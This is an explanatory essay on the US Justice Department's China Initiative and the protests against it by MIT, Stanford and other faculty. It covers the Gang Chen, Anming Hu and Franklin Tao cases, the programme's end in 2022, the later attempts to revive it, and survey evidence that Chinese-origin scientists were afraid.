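# How US University Leaders and Faculty Protested the Targeting of Chinese-Origin Scientists

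## The China Initiative and the response at MIT

In November 2018 the US Department of Justice launched the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage and technology theft linked to China. Over the next three years prosecutors charged about two dozen academics under it, many of them Chinese-origin scientists, meaning researchers of Chinese birth or descent, whatever their citizenship. Most were accused of hiding ties to China, and few of theft or spying. University presidents, professors and scientific societies protested in public letters, arguing that the government was treating ancestry as grounds for suspicion and that the country would lose talent as a result. The Department ended the programme in February 2022. Matt Olsen, who announced the decision, cited criticism from scientists and academics but said a review had found no evidence of lowered standards for people with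 ties to China, according to the South China Morning Post's *US ending China Initiative amid concerns over racial profiling*.

Several of the best-known letters came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Its president wrote about the targeting of Chinese-origin scientists in 2019, a year and a half before federal agents arrested one of its professors.

### Purpose, charges and outcomes

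Attorney General Jeff Sessions announced the China Initiative alongside a case of the kind it was meant to pursue, in which a Chinese state-owned company, a Taiwanese company and three individuals were charged with economic espionage over trade secrets of the chipmaker Micron. *Criminalizing China*, by the legal scholar Margaret Lewis (2020), sets out the Justice Department's reasons for the initiative. More than 90 percent of the Department's cases of state-linked economic espionage between 2011 and 2018 involved China. The FBI also warned of "nontraditional collectors", meaning professors, scientists and students who gather know-how for China without being intelligence officers. Lewis found no earlier Department initiative named after a country.

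Universities were an awkward fit for the China Initiative. Xi Xiaoxing, a physicist whom the government had once accused of sharing sensitive technology with China, told NPR (2020) that academics do fundamental research, which they intend to publish, so "there is nothing to steal". Andrew Lelling, the US attorney for Massachusetts and one of the programme's leading prosecutors, agreed.

Lelling and his colleagues accused scientists of concealing foreign ties. A scientist who applies for a federal grant has to list other posts and sources of money so that the funding agency can judge whether the applicant has time for the work and whether someone else already pays for it. Leaving a foreign post, grant or affiliation off the form is a disclosure failure. Prosecutors could treat it as a false statement, which is a crime if the person knew it was false and it was "material", meaning it could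 influence the agency's decision. They could also charge wire fraud, which requires a scheme to get money or property by deceit and carries up to 20 years in prison, on the theory that the scientist had cheated the agency out of the grant.

*DOJ's China Initiative on Trial as Harvard Prof Faces Jury* (2021) reports Lelling's justification that a hidden Chinese connection can lead to "double-dipping", where both countries pay the same academic, and can mask a conflict of interest. Ambrose of the science-policy news service FYI quotes another official who presented the focus on disclosure as respect for the universities' own values of transparency and integrity. In practice, the rules had been looser than these justifications suggest. In an interview about the arrest of the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber, Lelling conceded that academics had received "mixed signals" about China, according to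 Times Higher Education's *US prosecutor acknowledges ‘mixed signals’ over China ties*.

The Department never published a full list of cases. MIT Technology Review compiled its own and, by December 2021, had counted at least 150 defendants in 77 cases, as The Daily Northwestern (2025) reports. It classed 23 of the cases as "research integrity" cases, which is consistent with Raymond's figure of about two dozen charged academics (Reuters, 2024). Fourteen of the people charged over research integrity had suspected links to Chinese talent-recruitment programmes, and prosecutors accused none of them of handing American intellectual property to China. About three-quarters of all the cases had produced no conviction by the time of the count, but this is a poor measure of failure because it includes prosecutions that had yet to reach trial.

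Juries convicted at least three professors, including Lieber, though press accounts have sometimes called him the only one. Lieber, who is not of Chinese origin, was the programme's most prominent conviction, and The American Conservative's *The China Initiative Wasn’t Racist* emphasises his case for that reason.

Franklin Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, faced ten counts over an undisclosed professorship at Fuzhou University. The investigation began when a visiting scholar, angry about an authorship dispute, demanded $300,000 from him and then reported him to the FBI as a spy. The FBI found no espionage. Prosecutors dropped two counts, and in 2022 a jury acquitted Tao on four and convicted him on four. The trial judge threw out three of the convictions, all for wire fraud, because the government had not proved a scheme to deprive anyone of money or property. The remaining conviction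 was for a false statement on a university form in September 2018. The Tenth Circuit reversed it by two votes to one in *United States of America v. Feng Tao* (2024). The majority assumed that Tao had lied but held that the lie could not have influenced a funding decision, because both federal agencies had approved his grants before he filed the form and the university applied for nothing afterwards. The dissenting judge thought it enough that agencies would want to know about such a professorship when awarding grants.

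A jury convicted Mingqing Xiao, a mathematician at Southern Illinois University, of filing false tax returns and failing to report a Chinese bank account that held more than $100,000. It cleared him of making a false statement, and the trial judge acquitted him of wire fraud, finding evidence that he meant to deceive but not that he meant to defraud. The Seventh Circuit upheld the convictions in 2023 in *United States of America v. Mingqing Xiao*, calling his defence "paper-thin". He was sentenced to a year of probation and ordered to pay just under $2,400 in fine and costs.

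Two of the three jury convictions stand, and only Lieber's involves lying about a Chinese affiliation. Some other academics pleaded guilty, including a former West Virginia University professor who admitted fraud connected with a Chinese talent programme. The record supports the critics on espionage, but it does not show that all the accused scientists were open about what they were doing. Tao told a colleague that his Chinese offer was a German one, and Xiao admitted to the FBI that he had feared for his job if his university learned of the money.

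### Reif's letter of June 2019

L. Rafael Reif, then MIT's president and himself an immigrant, wrote to "the members of the MIT community" on 25 June 2019. Reif's *Immigration is a kind of oxygen* (2019) opens by acknowledging that US officials have raised serious concerns about what is widely understood as a systematic Chinese effort to acquire technology. He says he is well aware of the risks of academic espionage, noting that he heads an institute that includes Lincoln Laboratory, where some of the research is classified. He allows that a few researchers of Chinese background may have acted in bad faith, but calls them "the exception and very far from the rule". He warns that in managing the risk, the country must not create "a toxic atmosphere of unfounded suspicion and fear".

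As evidence of that atmosphere, he cites faculty, postdoctoral researchers, staff and students who told him that they felt "unfairly scrutinized, stigmatized and on edge" in their dealings with government agencies because of their Chinese ethnicity alone. He adds that visa delays and hostile talk about immigrants together give the world the message that "the US is closing the door". He expects "serious long-term costs for the nation and for MIT".

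These claims are not equally well supported. The claim that bad faith is the exception is hard to dispute if prosecutions are the measure, since the Department charged about two dozen academics in a very large research workforce, but that count excludes any misconduct that went unnoticed. The claim about ethnicity is testimony about how people felt. That testimony may well be accurate, but it doesn't establish how agencies chose whom to scrutinise. The claim of long-term harm was a forecast. Richard Lester, MIT's associate provost, told the student newspaper that he knew of no faculty member whom these issues had directly affected, and that the number of students coming from China had not fallen. He described concerns that "had been brewing for a while", according to The Tech's *Reif emphasizes the value of immigrants in light of U.S. government actions*.

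Reif never names the China Initiative or the Justice Department, mentions no individual case, and asks the government for nothing specific. This may be partly because MIT, according to Lester, had acted mostly in private, through talks with officials in Washington. Lester said those talks had become "unbalanced" because people who had never worked in research found it hard to see that information flows in both directions in a collaboration.

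MIT was also tightening its own rules. In April 2019 it had introduced a review of "elevated risk" international proposals, in which a senior group could examine projects with certain countries, including China. The group considered who the collaborators were, how the project would handle intellectual property and data, and whether anyone could use the work for repression. Maria Zuber, the vice president for research, told The Tech that security depends on better processes and organisation, not on singling out an ethnic group. She distinguished the campus, which refuses grants that discriminate by citizenship or require permission to publish, from Lincoln Laboratory, where classified projects can require US citizenship and a security clearance. MIT was therefore willing to treat China as a special case when judging projects, but objected to treating people differently because of Chinese ancestry.

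Like Reif's letter, *Chinese scientists and US leadership in the life sciences*, an open letter by leaders in biomedical research and drug development, begins by insisting that the country must guard against espionage and prosecute those who engage in it, "whatever their origins". It also describes a climate of fear, but its signers are blunter about the cause. They attribute the fear to the actions of universities as well as government agencies, and say that some institutions had summarily dismissed scientists from China or of Chinese heritage. Reif's letter does not criticize universities.

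### The case against Gang Chen

Gang Chen, an MIT mechanical engineer who works on nanotechnology, was born in China and became a US citizen in 2000. In January 2020 customs officers searched him and his baggage when he returned from a trip to China. On 14 January 2021, in the last days of the Trump administration, federal agents arrested him. The complaint charged him with wire fraud, failing to report a foreign bank account and making a false statement on a tax return.

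The fraud charge centred on an application to the Department of Energy. In a sworn statement, Homeland Security agent Matthew McCarthy said that Chen had left five Chinese appointments out of a grant renewal proposal in March 2017 and out of a progress report two years later. McCarthy added that Energy Department officials had confirmed that Chen was required to disclose them. The Tech's *Mechanical engineering professor Gang Chen arrested on grant fraud charge* (2021) lists other arrangements in the statement, including a five-year contract with a state-owned development company in Beijing and a consultancy under which Chen agreed to recommend students to leading American universities.

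Prosecutors publicly presented the case as more than a matter of paperwork. GBH's *MIT Professor Arrested and Charged With Hiding Chinese Funding* (2021) quoted Lelling telling reporters that it "was not just about greed, but about loyalty to China". In its press release, *MIT Professor Arrested and Charged with Grant Fraud*, the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, quoted an email that Chen had sent himself in 2016. The office presented the email, which had lines such as "promote chinese collaboration", as a partial account of his efforts on China's behalf. His lawyers answered that the email was notes on someone else's lecture, and that prosecutors had cut the ending that made this clear. In February, Chen's lawyers asked the court to sanction Lelling for his public statements.

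The release also contained the figure that most shaped first impressions, the roughly $29 million in foreign funding that Chen had allegedly received since 2013, including $19 million from the Southern University of Science and Technology (SUSTech) in Shenzhen. The SUSTech money is easy to confuse with the US federal grants for Chen's research, which the release also put at $19 million in total.

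MIT's first response was careful. In *Distressing news about Professor Gang Chen* (2021), Reif called the news "surprising, deeply distressing and hard to understand", and added that any such charge was very serious. Eight days later, his *Letter to the community re. SUSTECH Relationship and Professor Chen* (2021) explained that the SUSTech money came from a 2018 agreement between that university and MIT. Chen was MIT's faculty director for the collaboration, but it belonged to his department. SUSTech had promised MIT $25 million over five years: $19 million for joint research and teaching, and $6 million as a gift for building renovation and a graduate fellowship. MIT had received about half, which supported a number of professors.

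This refutes the claim that Chen received $19 million from SUSTech. SUSTech's payments went to MIT and totalled roughly $12.5 million for all purposes by January 2021. Reif did not account for the other $10 million in the government's total, and he declined to discuss the specifics of the case, so his letter leaves open whether Chen should have disclosed his own appointments. MIT also paid for Chen's defence, which Harvard had not done for Lieber.

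### The faculty letter

Chen's colleagues went further in a letter to Reif, which began to circulate on 19 January 2021. Yoel Fink, a materials scientist, led the drafting. The letter had more than 100 signatures when it reached Reif two days later and about 170 by the following week. Fink told Chemistry World that the organisers kept the names confidential for fear of retribution. The letter, published in the MIT Faculty Newsletter (2021), addresses the government's allegations one at a time.

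| Allegation, as the faculty stated it | The faculty's answer |
| --- | --- |
| Chen and his group received $29 million in foreign funding | MIT received the money, which benefited many professors and students |
| SUSTech is a proxy for the Chinese government | MIT's leadership approved the partnership and appointed Chen to lead it; most major universities are public institutions |
| Chen hid his Chinese ties from the Energy Department | His online CV has 62 references to China, and his papers credit the supposedly hidden funders |
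| He recommended students for Chinese posts and awards, and reviewed proposals for a Chinese funding agency | Both are routine parts of a professor's job |
| He defrauded taxpayers of $19 million in federal grants | Nobody has substantiated this; dozens of publications show what the grants paid for |

In their answer about SUSTech, the professors wrote that if officials think research partnerships with Chinese state universities are improper, they can address that through legislation or executive authority. Prosecuting one participant in an approved partnership punishes him for violating a policy that nobody had adopted.

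The signers' reply on concealment matters most in law, but it is only a partial answer. A public CV does not satisfy a grant applicant's duty to fill in the form, though it does make an intent to deceive much harder to believe, since people don't usually show reviewers what they are trying to hide. The signers seem to have recognized this gap, because they added that there are "many innocuous explanations for omissions on forms". They did not discuss the bank account, which was a real omission because a jury later convicted Xiao of failing to report a Chinese account.

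A grand jury indicted Chen on 19 January, the day the letter began to circulate, on two counts of wire fraud and one each for the account and the tax return. Keith Nelson, an MIT chemist who made his signature public, found the indictment "amazingly thin" once the innuendo about millions in hidden research money was gone. But the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Massachusetts still repeated the $29 million claim in its 20 January press release, *MIT Professor Indicted on Charges Relating to Grant Fraud*, two days before Reif explained the SUSTech money.

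The professors also questioned the motive for the arrest, citing a February 2020 interview with the journal *Science* in which Lelling said that "unfortunately, a lot of our targets are going to be Han Chinese". He argued that if the French government were targeting American technology, investigators would be looking for Frenchmen. The professors saw "racial undertones" in the remark. Lelling had rejected that reading on the day of Chen's arrest, saying, "We look for conduct, not for ethnicity."

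Lelling's argument has some force for actual espionage, since a state may well recruit among people with family or professional ties to it. But his analogy is flawed, because "Frenchmen" are citizens of France, while "Han Chinese" is an ethnic group that includes many Americans, Chen among them. The argument is also weaker for the offence prosecutors were charging, because anyone can omit something from a form. Lieber's prosecution shows that a scientist of another background could become a target through his links to China, but not that investigators looked equally hard at everyone with such links. Settling that would require knowing how the government treated scientists with similar omissions and no Chinese ancestry, and neither Lelling nor the faculty offered such a comparison.

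### Dismissal

A judge dismissed all the charges before trial, on 20 January 2022, after prosecutors concluded that they could not sustain them, as Thomas (2022) reported for the American Institute of Physics (AIP). Chen has argued that the Energy Department did not expect him to disclose the activities, and that prosecutors failed to obtain the evidence of this and turn it over, according to AIP. If he is right, the prosecution's central premise was mistaken, because it relied on a disclosure requirement that McCarthy said officials had confirmed. Chen asked Congress and the Justice Department to review the matter and hold individuals accountable.

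In *Welcome news re. Professor Gang Chen* (2022), Reif wrote much more openly than he had a year earlier. He described "having had faith in Gang from the beginning" and called what the family had been through "a damaging process". By then, prosecutors in two cases had tried to bar any mention of the name "China Initiative" in court, ASEE Prism (2022) reported, because they expected defence lawyers to use it to win sympathy for their clients. Lelling, who had moved to private practice, wrote on LinkedIn that the Department had "lost its focus".

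## The Stanford faculty letter and the letters that followed

On 8 September 2021, 177 Stanford University professors wrote to Attorney General Merrick Garland and asked him to end the China Initiative. The MIT professors had earlier written to their own president in defence of one colleague. Two physicists, Steven Kivelson and Peter Michelson, organised the Stanford letter, and over the following months professors at other universities endorsed it or copied it.

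### The letter to Garland

The signers came from more than 40 departments, mostly in the physical and natural sciences, and made the letter public on 13 September. Reichman's *Stanford Professors Urge End to US Government’s “China Initiative”*, a post on the blog of the American Association of University Professors, reproduces the text. Like Reif, the professors began by conceding that the United States has to protect intellectual property and information essential to its security, that it is important to address theft and economic espionage sanctioned by the Chinese government, and that failing to disclose a foreign post or funding is a problem.

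The Stanford faculty complained that the programme had "deviated significantly from its claimed mission". They said it singled out researchers of Chinese origin, because investigations often began with a researcher's connections to China and no evidence of wrongdoing, and the government pressed universities to investigate people on the same basis. They also said that most of its academic cases had nothing to do with espionage or theft, so presenting them as national security work misled the public. Finally, they said the programme was harming American science by creating a hostile atmosphere that kept talented people from coming or staying.

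On this last point they cited a 2018 American Society for Engineering Education study, which found that 28.4 percent of engineering professors in the United States were Asian. The figure indicates how much engineering departments could lose, but it covers all Asian faculty and doesn't measure how many scientists had left or stayed away. Like the MIT faculty, the professors objected that investigators in the Gang Chen case had treated refereeing and recommendation letters as evidence of "extensive dealings with the PRC".

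They asked Garland to end the programme and develop an alternative that avoided racial profiling and did not discourage useful collaboration. They did not say what the alternative should contain.

### Were the charges accurate?

The claim about espionage is the easier one to check, and the case record supports it, since prosecutors mostly accused academics of hiding ties to China.

The professors wrote that the lack of espionage cases was unsurprising because academic research is open. That explanation is less certain, because espionage is also hard to prove, and a prosecutor who suspects it may settle for a charge that needs less evidence. The case list alone isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

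The charge of singling people out is harder to judge because, although many of the accused academics were of Chinese origin, such scientists are presumably more likely than others to hold posts in China. The proportion by itself therefore doesn't show bias. The professors relied on a magazine article about investigations, which quoted research by Jenny Lee of the University of Arizona, and on what Randy Katz, Berkeley's vice chancellor for research, had told a congressional roundtable. Jay Bratt, a senior counterintelligence official at the Justice Department, denied the charge in much the same words as Lelling, according to The College Fix's *Stanford professors urge Justice Department to end program*.

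The best evidence for the professors came from a trial that was still unresolved when they wrote. The defendant, Anming Hu, was a Chinese-born Canadian citizen and an engineer at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville. At his trial in June 2021, FBI agent Kujtim Sadiku testified that he had acted on a tip whose source he could not remember. He had searched for Hu on Google and used an online translator to read Chinese documents about a short-term teaching award Hu had received through one of China's talent programmes, which recruit scientists working abroad. Sadiku opened an economic espionage case on that basis. He asked Hu to spy for the United States, and Hu refused. Agents then followed Hu and his son for 21 months and found no espionage.

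Prosecutors instead charged Hu with three counts of wire fraud and three of making false statements. Since 2011, Congress has barred NASA from spending money on collaboration with China or Chinese-owned companies. The government argued that Hu had hidden a post at Beijing University of Technology, causing his own university to certify falsely that it was complying. But a university grants administrator had assured Hu by email that the restriction did not apply to faculty. The jury could not agree, and the Department said it would retry him. On 9 September, the day after the date on the Stanford letter, Judge Thomas Varlan acquitted him on all counts, ruling that no rational jury could find that he had schemed to defraud NASA. The university had dismissed Hu but later reinstated him.

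Hu's case closely fits the professors' description. A connection with China set off the investigation, and prosecutors charged him with fraud only after the search for spying had failed. This is one case, however, and a link to a talent programme apparently drew the agent's attention. It is not known whether he would have pursued a scientist who was not of Chinese origin but had the same award.

### Endorsements

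The organisers, who called themselves Winds of Freedom after Stanford's German motto, put a copy of the letter online with instructions for collecting signatures. The page of Winds of Freedom (2021) records these endorsements:

| Date | Endorsers |
| --- | --- |
| 30 September 2021 | 214 faculty members at the University of California, Berkeley |
| 12 October 2021 | 167 at Temple University |
| 18 October 2021 | 198 at Princeton University |
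| 25 October 2021 | 430 at the University of Michigan |
| 9 November 2021 | The Faculty Senate of Southern Illinois University |
| 18 November 2021 | 1,113 academics and administrators at 218 institutions, through the advocacy group APA Justice |
| 10 January 2022 | 192 at Yale University |

Including the original 177, 2,491 people signed if nobody signed twice. The endorsement from Southern Illinois, which employed Mingqing Xiao, came from an elected body instead of a list of individuals. In February 2022, 168 University of Pennsylvania professors sent Garland their own letter (The Daily Pennsylvanian, 2022).

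The number of signatures shows that the complaint had support far beyond the universities whose professors had been arrested. The signatures add little to the evidence, because most signers signed the same text. Yale Daily News' *A chilling, hostile environment* notes that the Yale letter repeated whole phrases from Stanford's and that the vast majority of its signers were scientists and medical faculty.

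University presidents were more cautious. Stanford's president, Marc Tessier-Lavigne, said at an online event in October 2021 that he was "deeply concerned" about the challenges facing people of Chinese descent. In the remarks quoted in Stanford News' *Stanford community members participate in event decrying the racial profiling of scientists*, he did not ask the government to end the programme.

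### The Stanford Review and the "no secrets" reply

Stanford students published the most detailed criticism of the letter in the Stanford Review, a student newspaper, on 23 September 2021. *Nothing to See Here* addressed the professors' charges in turn. The students agreed that nobody should face scrutiny for identity alone, but thought it natural for a programme against Chinese espionage to focus on people connected to China. They argued that disclosure failures can threaten national security because China uses hidden appointments to build networks of scientists it can later get information from. They found the warning about lost talent the most persuasive part of the letter. They proposed explaining the programme better to the public, and complained that the professors had suggested no replacement for it.

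The students' main example was a researcher at Ohio State University who admitted falsifying grant applications to the National Institutes of Health to hide ties to more than five Chinese universities. Agents arrested him in Alaska as he tried to leave for China with two laptops, three phones and several USB drives. The students did not identify any stolen information, so the case is weak evidence of espionage, but it does show that a failure to disclose can be sustained deception rather than an oversight.

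Kivelson and Michelson answered in The Stanford Review's *Stanford Professors Respond to the Review on DOJ's China Initiative*. They mainly argued that Stanford's rules forbid research programmes that require secrecy, with limited exceptions. They wrote that secrets "cannot be stolen from Stanford laboratories" because nobody generates any there. Professors who consult for companies or do classified work for the government have to keep that work separate from their work on campus.

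Kivelson and Michelson also corrected the students' claim that the programme had produced "dozens of successful convictions". The Justice Department web page the students had linked to mostly listed indictments, they wrote, and there were few convictions. They added that none of the indictments of university faculty alleged espionage, and offered Hu's acquittal as the prime example of what had gone wrong. They slightly overstated the ruling by writing that the judge, Varlan, had found Hu "innocent", since he had decided only that the government's evidence could not support a conviction.

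The "no secrets" argument, which Xi Xiaoxing had also made, works well for finished research but less well for research in progress. Before publication, a laboratory has data, designs and ideas that its members haven't shared, and a visitor who takes them can publish or patent first. Confidential grant proposals can be misused in the same way. Kivelson and Michelson also acknowledged in a footnote that Stanford's rules allow some access to export-controlled or security-restricted information from elsewhere, provided that this doesn't restrict publication or exclude colleagues from the important parts of the work. Some protected information can therefore be on campus even if no one creates it there.

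Talent programmes raise a separate problem because they buy a scientist's time and expertise, which an American funding agency has reason to care about even if every result is public. In October 2026, a congressional committee released more than 700 pages of investigative records from the inspector general of the National Science Foundation, a major funder of university research. The records document undisclosed appointments and Chinese pay, some of it spanning several years and grants, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *How to Stop China’s Theft of Taxpayer-Funded Research* (2026).

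The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, used the records to promote the SIRA Act, a bill to bar federally funded collaboration with organisations on government restricted lists. The committee chose which records to publish, so they can't show how common such conduct is. Although the publication's title uses the word "theft", the violations it describes are concealment and conflicting commitments, which is closer to the professors' account of the academic cases. Still, the records are evidence that not all such omissions are harmless mistakes.

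The students' strongest argument was that China does not accept the distinction between open university research and military or commercial work. They cited "civil-military fusion", the Chinese policy of sharing technology between civilian institutions and the armed forces. Kivelson and Michelson conceded that the barrier between the two kinds of work might be lower in China and that their understanding of Chinese research was "far from complete", but they argued that this was irrelevant because Stanford produces no secrets.

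Whether an American professor should work with a laboratory that also serves the Chinese military is a separate question from whether anyone stole something. The military can read any published paper, but collaboration also passes on training and practical know-how, often well before anything is published. Prosecuting people for incomplete disclosure forms does little about this, because a fully disclosed collaboration transfers just as much. A rule about which institutions researchers may work with would address it directly, as would a review of individual projects like the one MIT introduced in 2019.

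### How the programme ended

Matt Olsen became head of the Justice Department's National Security Division in November 2021 and began a review of the China Initiative soon afterwards. He announced the result on 23 February 2022 in a speech at George Mason University, *Countering Nation-State Threats*. Olsen (2022) said the programme was "not the right approach" and that the Department would replace it with a broader strategy.

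He had heard from civil rights groups that the programme fuelled "a narrative of intolerance and bias", and from academics that the grant fraud cases could create a chilling atmosphere for scientists. He accepted that grouping cases under the China label had helped create a "harmful perception" that the Department applied a lower standard to conduct involving China, or viewed people with ethnic or family ties to China differently. He said the resulting loss of trust could damage national security.

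Olsen did not concede that the perception of bias was true, and he stressed his belief that "genuine national security concerns" had driven the Department's actions. He did not analyse in the speech how investigators had selected their targets. He described the review as forward-looking and said the key question was whether the programme still served the Department's needs. His denial of bias therefore does little to confirm or refute the Stanford professors' first charge.

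The replacement, a Strategy for Countering Nation-State Threats, covers Russia, Iran and North Korea as well as China, though Olsen said that China's government "stands apart" and promised to be "relentless" against it. The changes for academics were more concrete:

- The National Security Division would actively supervise investigations and prosecutions over academic integrity and research security, meaning the protection of research from improper foreign acquisition or influence.
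- It would weigh the evidence of intent and materiality, along with any connection to national or economic security, and consider whether civil or administrative penalties would suit the case better than a prosecution.
- If researchers voluntarily corrected earlier omissions and settled the matter with the funding agency, this would count against charging them.

These tests address weaknesses that had caused cases to fail in court. Hu's case failed for lack of intent to defraud, and Franklin Tao's last conviction would later be overturned for lack of materiality. The tests also come close to what the Stanford professors had wanted, since they leave disclosure mainly to funding agencies and espionage to prosecutors.

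It is harder to say whether the letters brought this about. Olsen attributed the concern about grant cases to "the academic and scientific community", and he described the same harm the professors had warned of. Most of the endorsements had come in by the time he took office. But he mentioned no particular letter, and others had made the same request earlier. In January 2021, a coalition of advocacy groups and science associations urged President-elect Biden to end the programme, as the Brennan Center for Justice (2021) announced. The Department's prosecutions were also failing. It dropped charges against five visiting Chinese scientists in July 2021, failed to convict Hu in September and abandoned the case against Gang Chen in January 2022. The letters probably helped by giving officials evidence that worry about the harm to science was widespread, but a new administration with this record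 in court might have changed course without them.

### The campaign against revival

Members of Congress soon tried to bring the programme back. In September 2024 the House of Representatives passed H.R. 1398, which would have required the Justice Department to set up a "CCP Initiative" to counter Chinese Communist Party spying on intellectual property and academic institutions. The vote was 237 to 180, with 23 Democrats joining 214 Republicans, and the White House opposed the bill (McKenzie, 2024, *House Pushes to Resurrect China Initiative*). House appropriators had separately told the Department to restore the programme, in a report attached to its 2025 spending bill.

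Kivelson and Michelson wrote to the leaders of both chambers on 8 October 2024 to ask them to reject both measures. The Asian American Scholar Forum's *Nearly 2,000 Scholars Nationwide Join Stanford Faculty in Opposing the Reinstatement* (2024) reported that 166 Stanford professors had signed the letter by the end of the month, along with 1,919 faculty and senior staff in 46 states and the District of Columbia. Both physicists are fellows of the Forum, a nonprofit that campaigns for Asian American and immigrant researchers.

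The 2021 letter to Garland had put racial profiling first, whereas the 2024 letter was mostly about competition for talent. The professors cited a National Academies report that found the inflow of scientists had fallen since 2018 and called the programme's focus on fundamental research "highly problematic". They argued that discouraging talented people risks "far greater damage than any plausible loss" from espionage or theft. This may be true, but they estimated neither the damage nor the loss. They also argued, as the 2021 letter had not, that Chinese students who go home take with them an appreciation of a free society.

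H.R. 1398 went to the Senate Judiciary Committee but never came to a Senate vote. The 2025 spending bill did not become law either. House appropriators tried again the following year, and the House Appropriations Committee's *FY26 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Bill Summary* listed "re-establishment of the DOJ China Initiative" among the bill's measures against China. Kivelson and Michelson sent another letter in July 2025, signed by more than 1,000 people, including six Nobel laureates. According to Samson's *House drops effort to revive China Initiative* (2026), the committee approved its package in September, 34 to 28, with the instruction still in it. Negotiators then left it out of the final compromise, which both chambers passed by large majorities in January 2026.

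The Asian American Scholar Forum's *Community Victory* (2026) calls this "a direct result" of its community's efforts, and Kivelson said it showed that the government pays attention to researchers. They have a stronger claim to credit than in 2022, because they had asked Congress to remove one specific passage and it did. But more than 80 advocacy groups and 24 members of Congress had asked for the same thing, and a contested instruction is easy to trade away in a bill that needs votes from both parties. The House committee's summary of its 2027 bill doesn't mention reviving the programme.

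Prosecutors can still bring cases without a named programme. At the University of Michigan, they accused three Chinese researchers of smuggling biological materials and dropped the charges in February 2026, according to CODEPINK, a campaign group that considers the cases politically motivated. Michigan's president, Domenico Grasso, responded to the federal pressure by promising cooperation. He told Congress in March that the university had ended a partnership with Shanghai Jiao Tong University and was seeking to work more closely with federal intelligence, Michigan Public (2026) reported. Faculty leaders had pressed him in February to act on a vote of 2,744 to 203 for measures including legal support for international staff, but the Senate Advisory Committee on University Affairs' *Resolution Supporting Immigrants Who Work and Study at the University of Michigan* (2026) shows that their concern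 was immigration enforcement in general. After Danhao Wang, a Michigan researcher whom federal agents had questioned, died in March, a California scholars' group wrote to Grasso twice to demand accountability, and the World Socialist Web Site (2026), a partisan outlet, reported in May that the university had made no statement to the campus as a whole.

Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor now in private practice, believes the old programme has returned in substance. "I think now we are clearly in an era of China Initiative 2.0," he told a panel hosted by the Asian American Scholar Forum in June 2026 (Seth, 2026, *'China Initiative 2.0'*). Fisher described a "large uptick" in federal and state investigations of researchers with links to China, including home searches and stops at the border, but said most had not led to charges. Lawyers hired by worried scientists are well placed to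 notice such a change, but they can't easily measure it. Investigations that end without charges rarely leave a public record, so outsiders can't yet compare their number with the number from 2018 to 2022.

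## Scientific societies, university associations and the evidence on fear

On 1 September 2021, the American Physical Society (APS), the country's largest organisation of physicists, with more than 50,000 members, asked Merrick Garland to reform the China Initiative, a week before the Stanford professors asked him to end it. In its *APS Letter About DOJ's China Initiative and Suggested Reforms*, also sent to Eric Lander, President Biden's science adviser, the society wrote that the programme was frightening colleagues of Asian descent, discouraging students from abroad and cutting short useful collaborations. Researchers have since tried to measure that harm, while universities have opposed proposals that would affect many more scientists than the prosecutions did.

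### The physicists' proposals

The APS conceded that foreign organisations might cultivate "covert, undisclosed relationships" with American researchers to acquire technology, and it called hiding a funded foreign post a breach of scientific integrity. But it objected to the government's response, arguing that prosecutors were arresting professors over unintentional disclosure failures that universities and funding agencies normally handle.

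The society's first proposal was to concentrate on espionage and the theft of intellectual property and trade secrets. It argued that the results of past cases showed the accused professors were "not security risks". The results don't show this, because a scientist can be a security concern without having committed a crime. A better argument would have been that prosecutors had charged almost none of these professors with spying or theft.

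The APS also wanted the China Initiative named for the crime instead of the country, and suggested "Securing US Intellectual Property Initiative". The Justice Department dropped the China label six months later. Since a new name would not change how agents choose their targets, the society also asked the Department to apply President Biden's executive order on racial equity, but it did not explain how the order would affect those choices.

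It proposed a formal protocol for disclosure failures. If the Department found "exclusively administrative issues", it would bring in the researcher's university and professional organisations, and hand over the case where appropriate. But whether an omission is administrative depends on why the scientist made it, which investigators often can't know at the start. Universities aren't always lenient either. The University of Tennessee dismissed Anming Hu before a court acquitted him.

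The society also wanted to give researchers a limited period to correct earlier omissions. This was a sensible response to rules that even Andrew Lelling admitted had sent mixed signals, and it would have given agencies information they might never have found themselves. Someone who had deliberately hidden a position could also have used this period. Matt Olsen's 2022 policy was more cautious, since it encouraged voluntary corrections without guaranteeing immunity.

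The last and most far-reaching of the major proposals came from the APS, which asked the government to review past cases for racial bias and violations of due process, and to pay researchers who were not convicted whatever they needed to re-establish their careers. Federal law already lets some acquitted defendants recover lawyers' fees, but only if the prosecution was vexatious, frivolous or in bad faith. The APS's much looser test would clearly have covered Hu and Gang Chen, but also Franklin Tao, whose last conviction an appeals court overturned even though it assumed he had lied. Olsen did not adopt the proposal.

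Other scientific societies had issued warnings earlier. In March 2019, three associations of Chinese American biomedical researchers published a letter in *Science* titled *Racial profiling harms science*. That September, 60 scientific, engineering and education organisations wrote to federal officials asking that new security measures not damage open research. These warnings were about what might happen, and came before any large survey of the scientists concerned.

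### Surveys of fear

A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful activity, such as working with colleagues in China, for fear of investigation. To show one, researchers need to know what scientists did as well as how they felt, and need some reason to think government policy was the cause.

The APS relied on a survey of international physics students and early-career scientists who had chosen not to study or work in the United States. Nearly half saw the country as "unwelcoming to foreigners". The survey can't show that this belief kept anyone out, because it didn't include people who came, and they might have given the same answer just as often. The respondents were also not all Chinese, and some might have found the country unwelcoming because of its visa rules or its politics without having heard of the China Initiative.

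Jenny Lee and Xiaojie Li of the University of Arizona designed a better study, which put the same questions to scientists of Chinese descent and to others. Working with the Committee of 100, an organisation of prominent Chinese Americans, they surveyed 1,949 faculty members, postdoctoral researchers and graduate students at 83 American research universities in the summer of 2021. About half of the scientists of Chinese descent reported considerable fear or anxiety about government surveillance, compared with about 12 percent of the others. Among non-citizens, 42 percent of those of Chinese descent said that FBI investigations or the China Initiative had affected their plans to stay, compared with 7 percent of the rest.

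Lee and Li found a smaller gap in behaviour. Among scientists with recent research ties to China, about 20 percent of those of Chinese descent had ended or suspended a collaboration early, compared with 12 percent of the others. Most of the Chinese-descent scientists who had done so said they wanted to distance themselves because of the China Initiative.

Participation was voluntary, and scientists who felt threatened may have been more likely to answer. This could have inflated the overall level of reported fear. It could also have widened the gap between the groups if the topic drew in worried scientists of Chinese descent more than their worried colleagues. But this effect is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 50 percent and 12 percent.

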